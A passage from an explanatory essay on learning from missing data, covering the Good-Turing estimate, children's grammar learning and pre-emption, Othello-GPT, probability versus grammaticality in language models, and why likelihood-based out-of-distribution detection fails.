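| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

So the optimistic reply works for items that should have turned up several times. When *q* is near 1/*N*, an item's absence is weak evidence against it, and below that it's hardly evidence at all. Collecting more data lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it, because the absence of an item ten times as rare from a corpus ten times as large is still weak evidence.

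How many valid items lie beyond the boundary? The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *N*₁ items occur exactly once in a sample of *N*, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly *N*₁/*N*. To see why, remove one item at random from the sample and ask whether it would have been new to the rest. It would have been only if it had no second copy, and that is true of a share *N*₁/*N* of the sample. In symbols, with *qᵢ* as the probability of item *i*, the chance that the next item is new is the first sum below, and the expected value of *N*₁/*N* is the second:

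$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^N \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$$

Suppose a birdwatching club has 1,000 correct sightings on file, and 60 of them are of species seen only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 6% of future correct sightings should be of species new to the file. Suppose also that 1% of incoming reports are mistakes, all naming species that don't live in the area. Out of 10,000 reports, 594 would be correct and name a new species, and 100 would be mistakes. If the club rejected every report of an unfamiliar species, 86% of its rejections would be wrong. If the Good-Turing estimate were 0.1% instead, only about 10 correct reports would name a new species, against the same 100 mistakes, and 91% of the rejections would be right.

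The estimate gives only the total probability of unseen valid items and doesn't identify them. It also depends on what counts as the same item. Most long sentences in a corpus occur once, so nearly every future long sentence will be new, and the absence of any particular one is not evidence against it. A learner has to group sentences into patterns before an absence can be informative, and the data doesn't determine which grouping to use. Arbitrary facts may have no helpful grouping, and Kalai and colleagues use the same count, the number of facts seen once, to derive a lower bound on hallucination rates.

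### How children learn what not to say

In 1979 the linguist C. L. Baker described a puzzle now called Baker's paradox. English speakers say both "gave the books to the library" and "gave the library the books". They say "donated the books to the library" but reject "donated the library the books". Children generalise freely from one verb to another, and some say things like "Mom laughed the baby". The puzzle is how they stop making such errors if nobody corrects them.

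In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of young children talking with their mothers to see whether the mothers corrected the children's grammar. They found that the mothers' approval depended on whether a remark was true, not on whether it was grammatical. One mother answered "That's right" when her child said of her, "He a girl". Later researchers found that parents often give subtler feedback by repeating a faulty sentence in its correct form. Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that such feedback was too noisy to explain how children learn grammar. By his calculation, a child would have to repeat the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from the feedback that it was ungrammatical.

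*A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) raises a difficulty with treating gaps as evidence: if adults never say "goed" for six months, how many times might they have said it? Without some idea of that number, the child could unlearn any rare word. The word "went" can help the child estimate it. Suppose a child hears "went" twenty times a week, or 520 times in six months. If "goed" were an acceptable variant that adults chose once in a hundred times, the chance of never hearing it would be about half of one percent.

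Linguists call this mechanism pre-emption. Hearing a rival wording counts against the missing one whenever the speaker could have used either. The competing proposal, entrenchment, is that every use of a verb counts against the patterns in which it never appears, so that even "the baby laughed" is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby". The two proposals differ in how the learner estimates the expected number of appearances in the formula. Pre-emption also makes sense of the napkin sentences. Whenever people say "made it disappear", they could have said "disappeared it", but they seldom need to describe a sneeze that moves a napkin, so the learner hears few rival wordings that would count against the napkin sentences.

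Researchers have struggled to separate entrenchment from pre-emption in people, because verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in the rival wording. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) review the evidence in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* A 2015 study by Ben Ambridge and colleagues found entrenchment but not pre-emption, and their 2018 study found both but could rarely tell them apart. Experiments with invented languages avoid the overlap, because the experimenter controls everything the learner hears. Samara and colleagues ran five such experiments in 2025. All five supported pre-emption, and three showed no effect of entrenchment.

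Researchers disagree about whether language models learn from pre-emption. Guo and colleagues compared the surprisal (negative log probability) that 14 models assigned to the usual and unusual wordings for each verb. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual wording had 2.36 bits per word more surprisal than the usual one for verbs with one dominant rival wording, compared with 0.91 bits more for equally frequent verbs without one. They conclude that the models learn what not to say from competition between wordings.

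Wang and colleagues tested this by training small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed either the rival wording ("made me laugh") or, for comparison, the same number of other uses of that verb. If the rival wording counts as evidence against "Tommy laughed me", as pre-emption holds, removing it should make "Tommy laughed me" more probable. When they removed it for a single verb, such sentences mostly became less probable. The models seem to have learned from verbs such as "boil", which allow both "boiled the water" and "made the water boil", that the two patterns go together, so "made me laugh" counted as evidence for "laughed me". A weak effect in the predicted direction appeared only when the researchers removed the rival pattern for every verb.

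They also criticise the measure that Guo and colleagues used, because the gap between two wordings can widen when the usual one becomes more probable, even if the error becomes no less probable. That objection seems right, since a verb with a dominant rival is by definition one whose usual wording is common in the training data. However, the training experiment used only one small architecture and one type of error. Its models still learned the right preference, giving "made the baby laugh" a higher probability than "laughed the baby", but apparently not by treating each verb's rival wording as evidence against the error.

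### Othello-GPT

Games offer a cleaner test than language because the rules determine which moves are valid. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from legal games. The training data contained no boards, rules or illegal moves.

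The researchers gave the model partial games that it hadn't seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. After training on about 140,000 games between real players, it did so 5.17% of the time. An untrained copy chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time.

How the data was sampled could explain part of that gap. A random player eventually tries every legal move in any position that comes up often, so a move that never appears there is almost certainly illegal. Good players also avoid bad moves, so a move missing from their games could be illegal or just bad.

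But the two datasets also differ enormously in size. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports error rates for a harder task, generating two moves ahead, with different amounts of training data. With 20,000 games of each kind, GPT-2 made errors 34.7% of the time when trained on real players' games and 70.8% when trained on random ones. Random games gave a much lower error rate only with the full datasets, at 5.2% against 28.1% for real games. So the contrast between 0.01% and 5% is poor evidence that random sampling is better, since the amount of data may account for most of the difference.

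Another experiment in the 2022 paper shows that examples missing from the training data can still be valid. The researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained the model on 20 million of the remaining games. A learner that assumed random sampling would have been certain that the missing opening was illegal. Yet the model generalised to games that began with it, and its top move in them was illegal only 0.02% of the time. The test is lenient, though, because the model has to produce only one legal move per position and doesn't have to judge whether a particular unusual move is legal.

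### Probability and grammaticality

If gaps in the data taught a language model what is ungrammatical, one might expect ungrammatical sentences to get low probabilities and grammatical ones high probabilities, with a cut-off somewhere between. No such cut-off exists. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why by treating each sentence as the result of two things: the message that a speaker wants to convey, and whether the speaker makes an error in conveying it. If errors are rare and usually small, then approximately

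$$\log P(\text{correct sentence}) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(\text{faulty version}) \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

Here *m* is the message, ε is the chance of an error, and *A*, which is treated as constant, reflects the number of possible errors and the nearby messages. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the penalty for the error. This is why it works to compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail but otherwise say the same thing. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

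The message term doesn't cancel when the sentences are unrelated. If one message is a million times as common as another and an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, the faulty version of the common message is still 1,000 times as probable as the perfect version of the rare one. Hu and colleagues found a small case of this in GPT-2, which gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. A fixed probability cut-off also fails for a simpler reason. Probabilities add up to one, so at most a million sentences can each have a probability above one in a million, but a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences.

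Correcting for sentence length and word frequency helps a little. When Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English datasets, no score they tried had an AUROC above 0.75, which means that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. On the matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time. This difference is smaller than the theory might suggest, perhaps because many of the pooled sentences came from the same matched sets.

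Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, are more sceptical, even about pairs. They started from sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". For all eight models they tested, endings like "cold laptops" were more surprising on average than the ungrammatical word order. Endings like "cold tears" were about as surprising as the word order for seven models and more surprising for one. Hu and colleagues' account predicts something like this, because swapping water for laptops changes the message. But the result still matters for judging new items, because a strange but valid sentence and an ungrammatical one can get the same low probability.

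A minimal pair avoids this problem because somebody has supplied the right partner, whose probability shows roughly how probable the new sentence should have been if it were valid. In pre-emption, the rival wording provides the same comparison. "She disappeared the napkin" has an obvious partner, but the sneezing sentence and many other real novelties have no close one.

A model may still contain more information about grammar than its probabilities show. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell ordinary sentences from damaged ones. On human-made tests of English grammar, it separated good sentences from bad better than probability did. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it had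 picked up on grammar in particular. A probe trained only on English also worked in other languages. With one 9-billion-parameter model, its AUROC on Swedish was 0.83, against 0.66 for probability. The model had learned from ordinary text, but the probe was trained with labelled errors, which the researchers made by inserting, deleting and shuffling words in copies of about 50,000 sentences.

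## Why is low probability not a sign of error?

No probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, partly because a sentence's probability also depends on its message. A cut-off might seem more promising for photographs and sensor readings. Engineers can fit a density to the training data, which gives the probability per unit of space at every input, and flag new inputs where the density is low. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994 as a safeguard for neural networks, because a network has had little chance to learn how to handle an input with hardly any training examples near it.

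The proposal often fails in practice, and even a perfect density wouldn't make it reliable.

### House numbers that outscore photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea with Glow, an image model that can calculate the exact density of any picture. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they compared unseen CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. They measured bits per dimension, the number of bits the model uses to encode each colour value in a picture. Fewer bits mean a higher density, which researchers in this field usually call likelihood.

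The photographs took 3.464 bits per dimension to encode, and the house numbers took 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical house-number picture about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it had trained on, so a detector that flags low density would do worse than guessing.

Two other types of image model behaved the same way, and the effect also appeared with other pairs of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Neither averaging five models nor stopping the training early prevented this. Pictures of a single uniform colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). But a model trained on house numbers gave photographs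 a lower likelihood than house numbers, so the effect didn't hold when those datasets were swapped.

The gap that Nalisnick and colleagues reported may be somewhat exaggerated because they used SVHN's official test pictures. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that these come from a simpler distribution than the training pictures. That can't explain the result for clothing and digits, though.

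Why would unfamiliar pictures score so well? Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as the photographs but vary less around them. Suppose a model's density is a bell curve in *D* dimensions, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Data with the same centre and a standard deviation of σ then get an average log density of

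$$-\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{D\sigma^2}{2}$$

This rises as σ shrinks, so data that cluster near the centre score higher than the data that the model fits. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers derived an approximation that predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the model's parameters are. When they made pictures greyer, which reduces their variation, the likelihood rose.

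*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) attributes these high likelihoods to the simplicity of the pictures. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of its experiments, which starts from random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels. The simpler the picture becomes, the higher its likelihood. To correct for this, the 2019 paper subtracts the number of bits an ordinary image compressor needs from the number the model needs. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits per dimension for a house number and the compressor needs 2.1, while a photograph takes 3.5 and 4.6. The house number scores +0.3 and the photograph −1.1, so the house number is now more suspicious. Across many datasets, this score did about as well as existing detectors or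 better.

The problem persists in newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that a picture's complexity also strongly affects its likelihood under diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still listed the "likelihood paradox" as the reason for a family of corrections.

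### The same cubes in three units

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that even with a perfect model, low density need not pick out the odd items. Changing the units or coordinates used to describe the data can change an item's density without changing whether it is an error.

A workshop that makes cubes is enough to show this. The side *x* of each cube is between 0 and 1 metre, and its density is 2*x*, so large cubes are more common. A second inspector records the area of a face, *x*², and a third records the volume, *x*³. Each of these numbers determines the other two, so the three inspectors have exactly the same information. To convert a density from *x* to a new coordinate *f*(*x*), one divides by the rate at which *f* stretches the scale:

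$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

For the area this gives 2*x*/2*x* = 1, and for the volume 2*x*/3*x*² = 2/(3*x*).

| Side of the cube | Density by side | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 m | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

The first inspector flags the smallest cubes, the third flags the largest, and the second has no reason to flag any. None of them has made a mistake. All three agree that 1% of cubes have sides shorter than 10 centimetres, and they disagree only about how much space that 1% occupies.

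The example generalizes. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any continuous positive score assigned to the data points, some invertible change of coordinates makes each point's density equal to its score. In one dimension, this change stretches the axis at each point by the old density divided by the desired one. Requiring a particular overall distribution doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any outlier, some change of coordinates swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

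Pixel values are themselves the result of many choices, such as how manufacturers tuned the sensor and how software shrank the picture, which weakens the objection that nobody describes photographs in such contrived coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh also construct a case with ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a human eye, but they all fall within a region of colour space a thousandth the size of the black region, so the two have the same density and a density threshold can single out only the grey.

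Low density and error may well coincide in some coordinates. But an unlabelled training set doesn't show which ones, so someone has to choose them, and that choice is an inductive bias.

Text has probabilities rather than densities, so relabelling sentences doesn't change how probable they are. The difficulty is deciding which items to count together. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Suppose that half the pictures show dogs, half show cats, and the breeds within each species are equally common. A model that has learned the breeds perfectly gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%, so it rates every dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, although dogs make up half the data. A cruder model that distinguishes only "dog" and "cat" would be better for spotting horses, but useless for spotting a picture of a breed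 that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail depends on what the user wants to catch, and that it may be hard to specify even when the user knows what that is.

### The densest point is almost never drawn

The paradox extends to the pictures a model generates. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, but none of the pictures it generates look like house numbers.

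If a point's 3,072 coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. But each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre is nearly always close to 3,072, and the distance close to 55. The chance that a point lands within 50 of the centre is below one in ten trillion. Despite its high density, the region near the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability.

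The same thing happens with coin tosses, where no geometry is involved. If a coin comes up heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But the all-heads sequence almost never occurs, because it is only one sequence, while about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences have 75 heads.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes a different test. Samples from a high-dimensional model nearly all come from its typical set, where the log density is close to its average value. The test flags an input if its likelihood is far above or below the training average. It caught many of the cases that the simple threshold had missed, but results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one type of model to another.

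The data also doesn't determine which set of sequences counts as typical. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that one could remove a sequence with 75 heads from the coin's typical set and add the all-heads sequence. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the original.

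Li and colleagues make a similar argument about the bell curve. The point where all 3,072 numbers are 0 is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre, but ordinary in the average of its numbers, which should be close to 0. The point where every number is 1 is at the right distance from the centre, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The usual definition of the typical set also relies on density, so it has the same problem as in the cube example. For the inspector who measures face area, the density is the same everywhere, so every cube is typical.

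### The half of the ratio that the data leaves out

Suppose an input *x* came either from the training distribution, with density *p*(*x*), or from some other source. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it came from the other source are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{training source} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{training source})}$$

The training data help estimate only *p*(*x*). They contain no information about how the other source distributes its inputs, which is the numerator of the first fraction, or how often such inputs arrive. An input with low density may be even rarer under the other source, in which case it is probably valid.

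The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on how the cubes are measured. Suppose a second workshop makes cubes whose sides are equally likely to be any length up to 1 metre, so its density is 1 throughout. For a cube with a 10-centimetre side, the ratio of the second workshop's density to the first's is 1/0.2 = 5. An inspector who measures volume divides both densities by the same factor and also gets 5. All three inspectors therefore agree about which cubes are suspicious, but they can calculate the ratio only if they know about the second workshop.

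A plain density threshold also makes an assumption about the other source. It is equivalent to the ratio with a constant numerator, which treats odd inputs as spread evenly over the space. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop's proposal can be read this way. Serrà and colleagues' correction uses an image compressor as the other source. Other researchers have used a model trained on corrupted copies of the data or on a broad collection of pictures. Each choice is a guess about what odd inputs look like, and it works to the extent that the guess is right.

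This also explains why a better model of the data can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0 and odd ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio works out as

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)} = e^{2x-2}$$

so the larger *x* is, the more suspicious it is. The true density of the normal inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although 2 is far more likely to be odd. As a detector it has an AUROC of 0.855, where 0.5 would be guessing. Now replace it with a bell curve centred far to the left, say at −1,000. That is an absurd description of the data, but its density falls steadily as *x* grows, and the AUROC rises to 0.921, the best that any detector can do here. If the odd inputs came from a curve centred on −2, the same absurd model would be a terrible detector.

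Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real pictures. They took the features that an image classifier computes for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and fitted a mixture of bell curves to them, with one curve per category. Then they gradually replaced the fitted shape of the curves with a plain sphere. As they did, the mixture fit the ImageNet features less well but became better at detecting pictures from outside the 1,000 categories. Among models trained on celebrity faces, those that assigned faces the lowest likelihoods were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. Detection improved as those likelihoods rose, up to a point, and then got worse.

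A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet flagged pictures of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well. It failed badly on close-ups of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias. A model that has learned how neighbouring pixels usually fit together can assign a high likelihood to pictures of things that were not in its training data.

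*The (Butter)fly Dream* (Niimi, 2026) tests, on a small scale, how much it helps to have examples from the other source. Niimi took 198 clips from an animated film, each under a second long, and had three simple generators continue the first five frames of each clip. Niimi then fed the real and generated versions to a published simulation of a fly's visual system, trained only to estimate motion. A classifier trained on the simulation's labelled responses to both kinds of clip told them apart with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.99. Densities fitted only to the responses to real clips reached 0.56 to 0.69. In several variants of the test, their AUROC fell below 0.5, in one case to 0.26, so generated clips looked more normal than real ones. The lowest values were for a generator whose clips are smoother than the film.

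The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on the same kind of fake it was tested on. The density model was fitted to fewer than 200 real clips in 260 dimensions, and Niimi didn't tune the detectors. He reports the result as a side observation, and it is weak evidence of how well a carefully built density detector could do. Still, the earlier results on simple pictures would lead one to expect smooth clips to score higher than real ones.

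### Is the model at fault?

Zhang and colleagues defend the likelihood principle. They argue that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so the true density of a house number is zero and a perfect model would reject it. Changing the coordinates wouldn't matter, because a density of zero would still be zero. In their view, if real models give house numbers a high density, the models have estimated it wrongly.

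A small error is enough to make invalid items more probable than valid ones. Suppose there are a million valid items, all equally probable, and 100 invalid ones. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the valid items to the invalid ones, divided equally. Each invalid item then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any valid item. Yet the model produces an invalid item only once in 10,000 attempts, and its average loss on valid data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156. This would explain how a CIFAR-10 model can assign such high probability to house numbers and still never generate one. It also shows why tests on fresh valid data don't expose the problem.

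Zhang and colleagues also found a wrong model outperforming the right one, but drew a different lesson than Li and colleagues. They treated one Glow model as the true source of the data, so they knew its density exactly, and trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first. At detecting celebrity faces, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy 0.98. They took this as a sign of a problem with assuming that the normal and odd sources overlap, meaning that the normal source could in principle produce the odd inputs. If the sources don't overlap, the true density always does best. From the point of view of the ratio, the result isn't strange, because the true density was never the right score.

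Much depends on whether the sources overlap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the pixels would make every picture possible under either source. Wang, Dai and colleagues also resist blaming the model in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020). They devised another test based on typicality, and take its success as a sign that a model can fail the likelihood test without being badly calibrated. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

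Estimation error is a convincing part of the explanation for house numbers. It is hard to believe that a perfect model of animal and vehicle photographs would assign house numbers a likelihood thousands of bits higher than the photographs. Zhang and colleagues also show that one can train a model to give particular odd pictures a low density while keeping a high likelihood on normal ones, so models without the fault exist and fit the data about equally well. But ordinary training doesn't find them. The researchers found such models by using the pictures to be rejected as chosen negative examples in training.

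Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score computed from a single input, even a perfect density, there is some other source that the score can't tell from the normal one any better than chance. For example, one can take points from a two-dimensional bell curve and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new points all lie in two of the four quadrants, so the difference is easy to see in a scatter plot. But their distances from the centre and their densities under the original curve haven't changed, so no density threshold can detect the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one has to specify which odd inputs matter before asking how good a detector is.

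Even if they are right about estimation error, their argument rescues the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task from detecting errors. Consider again the shelter that takes only black cats, and suppose someone has a perfect density for its photographs. A photograph of a ginger cat has density zero, because the shelter would never produce one. A doctored photograph of a black cat with six legs has density zero as well. Suppose the task is to accept pictures of real cats and reject fakes. The useful ratio is then

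$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{error})}{p(x \mid \text{valid novelty})}$$

together with how often each kind turns up. The shelter's photographs contain no examples of either.

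## Where do self-supervised methods get their examples of what is wrong?

The shelter's photographs contain neither errors nor valid novelties, so a training method that needs examples of either has to get them elsewhere. Many self-supervised methods make their own by altering real items, or combining real items from different places, and then train the model to tell the results from the originals. The software records the alterations it makes, so the results don't have to be labeled by hand. But nobody checks whether an altered item is wrong. Whoever picks the alterations decides what the model will treat as an error, usually without saying so.

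### Telling data from noise

In 2010, Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation. It mixes the training data, which have distribution *p*, with an equal number of artificial items from a noise distribution *q*, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. For an item *x*, the best possible classifier gives

$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{real} \mid x)}{P(\text{noise} \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

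Gutmann and Hyvärinen wanted to estimate densities, and anyone who can calculate the noise density *q*(*x*) can recover the data density *p*(*x*) from the classifier's score. But when the classifier is used to detect errors, its score depends only on the likelihood ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Suppose a valid sentence makes up one in a million items in the data and one in 100,000 in the noise. The classifier gives it a 9% chance of being real. If a misprint makes up only one in a billion items in the data but one in a trillion in the noise, the classifier gives it a 99.9% chance.

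The choice of noise also affects how a model judges the many new items that appear in neither the data nor the noise. Suppose the data are the even numbers from 2 to 100, and we want to judge 7 and 150. If the noise consists of the numbers from 101 to 200, the rule "accept anything up to 100" separates data from noise perfectly. It accepts 7 and rejects 150. If we keep the same data but use the odd numbers below 100 as noise, the rule "accept even numbers" also separates the two perfectly, but it rejects 7 and accepts 150.

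Replaced-token detection applies this idea to text. In ELECTRA, a language model that Kevin Clark and colleagues published in 2020, a small generator fills in blanked-out words, and the main model labels every word as original or replaced. Given "The early bird catches the worm", the generator might replace "worm" with "beetle". The main model has to label "beetle" as replaced, although the sentence is still correct English. At best, it can compare how often "beetle" occurs there in real text with how often the generator puts it there. It learns where the generator's guesses differ from real text, which isn't quite the same as learning what is wrong.

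### Pairs that don't belong together

Contrastive learning makes its negatives out of pairs. For pictures, *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The software makes two altered copies of each picture in a batch, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. An encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, processes every copy. Training pulls the features of the two copies together and pushes them away from those of all the other pictures. For copy *i* with partner *j*, the loss is

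$$-\log \frac{e^{\,u_i \cdot u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,u_i \cdot u_k/\tau}}$$

Here *u* is a copy's feature vector scaled to length 1, the dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, and τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest matches.

Each negative example is a pair of valid pictures that the method treats as mismatched, but some of these pairs do belong together. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so in a batch of 256 pictures, about 25 of the other 255 show the same kind of thing as any given picture. Training therefore pushes a picture of a frog away from pictures of other frogs as well as from pictures of trucks. Researchers call these same-category pairs false negatives. They also occur when a model learns to match photographs with captions, since "a dog on a beach" may describe several photographs in the batch, but only one counts as correct.

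Most negatives do show something else, so the features still group similar pictures fairly well. When class labels are available, Sehwag and colleagues use them to treat pictures of the same category as positives. Without labels, the method can't distinguish a false negative from a real one.

### Learning without negatives

Without negatives, which are examples of what is wrong, a model can learn to accept every input. An energy-based model, for example, gives each input a number, its energy, which should be low for valid inputs and high for the rest. If training only lowers the energy of real examples, the network can succeed by giving every input the same low energy, a failure called collapse. Contrastive methods prevent this by raising the energy of chosen negatives, but a picture with thousands of colour values can be wrong in far more ways than any set of negatives can cover.

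Non-contrastive methods prevent collapse in other ways. In SimSiam and BYOL, both from 2020, a second network predicts the features of one altered copy of a picture from those of the other. This would be trivially easy if the encoder gave every picture the same features, so SimSiam treats the target features as fixed at each step, which prevents training from making them easier to predict. Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) note in *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* that SimSiam quickly collapses without this restriction. BYOL computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

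Joint-embedding prediction extends this approach to hidden parts of an input. The model predicts the missing part's features, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. This is a useful inductive bias, but preventing collapse only stops the encoder from treating all inputs alike and doesn't identify which unseen inputs are wrong.

### Altered pictures as stand-ins for anomalies

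Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built a series of anomaly detectors on self-supervised features. The detectors' scores are now mainly of historical interest, but we can still learn from how they fail.

In rotation prediction, the software turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to tell which rotation was used. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues) gives the example of a zebra, whose stripes may be enough to identify it, though telling whether it is upside down takes some knowledge of its shape. In *Discovering Anomalous Data with Self-Supervised Learning*, Li and Sohn (2021) trained a network this way and fitted a separate detector to its features. With one CIFAR-10 category as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the detector's average AUROC was 0.913.

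CSI, which Jihoon Tack and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines contrastive learning with rotation. It treats a rotated copy of a picture as a negative, as if it were a different picture, whereas an ordinary contrastive method might treat it as another view of the same one. Tack and colleagues hoped that rotated copies would stand in for the unknown anomalies. Li and Sohn used a similar method and reached 0.925 on the same test.

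SSD adds no rotated negatives. It trains an encoder by ordinary contrastive learning, sorts the features of the training pictures into clusters, and measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest one:

$$s(x) = \min_m\,(z-\mu_m)^{\top}\,\Sigma_m^{-1}\,(z-\mu_m)$$

*z* is the new picture's feature list, μ is the centre of a cluster, and Σ describes how much the cluster spreads in each direction. A deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but 25 where it is 1. Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the most spread were the least useful for spotting outliers, so this scaling matters. Across four collections of pictures, SSD did about as well as detectors trained with class labels, and sometimes better.

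The altered copies are good examples of what is wrong only if altering a picture makes it abnormal. A photograph of a starfish taken from above is just as valid after a quarter turn. Li and Sohn also count horizontally flipped pictures as different from the originals, although a flipped photograph of a cat is still an ordinary photograph of a cat. Yousef and colleagues point out that the approach assumes that the alteration actually changes the data and that the altered copies resemble the true anomalies.

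A test on factory defects shows how much depends on that resemblance. In MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, the anomalies are scratches, stains and similar faults. Rotation prediction scored 0.863 and contrastive learning with altered copies scored 0.865. Li and Sohn's CutPaste, which cuts a patch out of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture, scored 0.952. The training photographs were the same, and the improvement came from negatives that look much more like local damage. CutPaste would make poor negatives for photographs of gravel, because moving a patch usually produces another normal picture of gravel.

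Better features don't always make a better detector either. Yousef and colleagues trained a contrastive model on single CIFAR-10 categories for thousands of passes through the data. Its ability to detect anomalies peaked within a few hundred passes and then fell sharply, while a simple classifier trained on its features stayed about as accurate. Contrastive training pushes the features of different pictures apart, and this had spread the normal pictures so evenly through the feature space that almost any anomaly landed near some of them. SimSiam, which doesn't push pictures apart, showed no comparable decline.

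### Surprise at impossible videos

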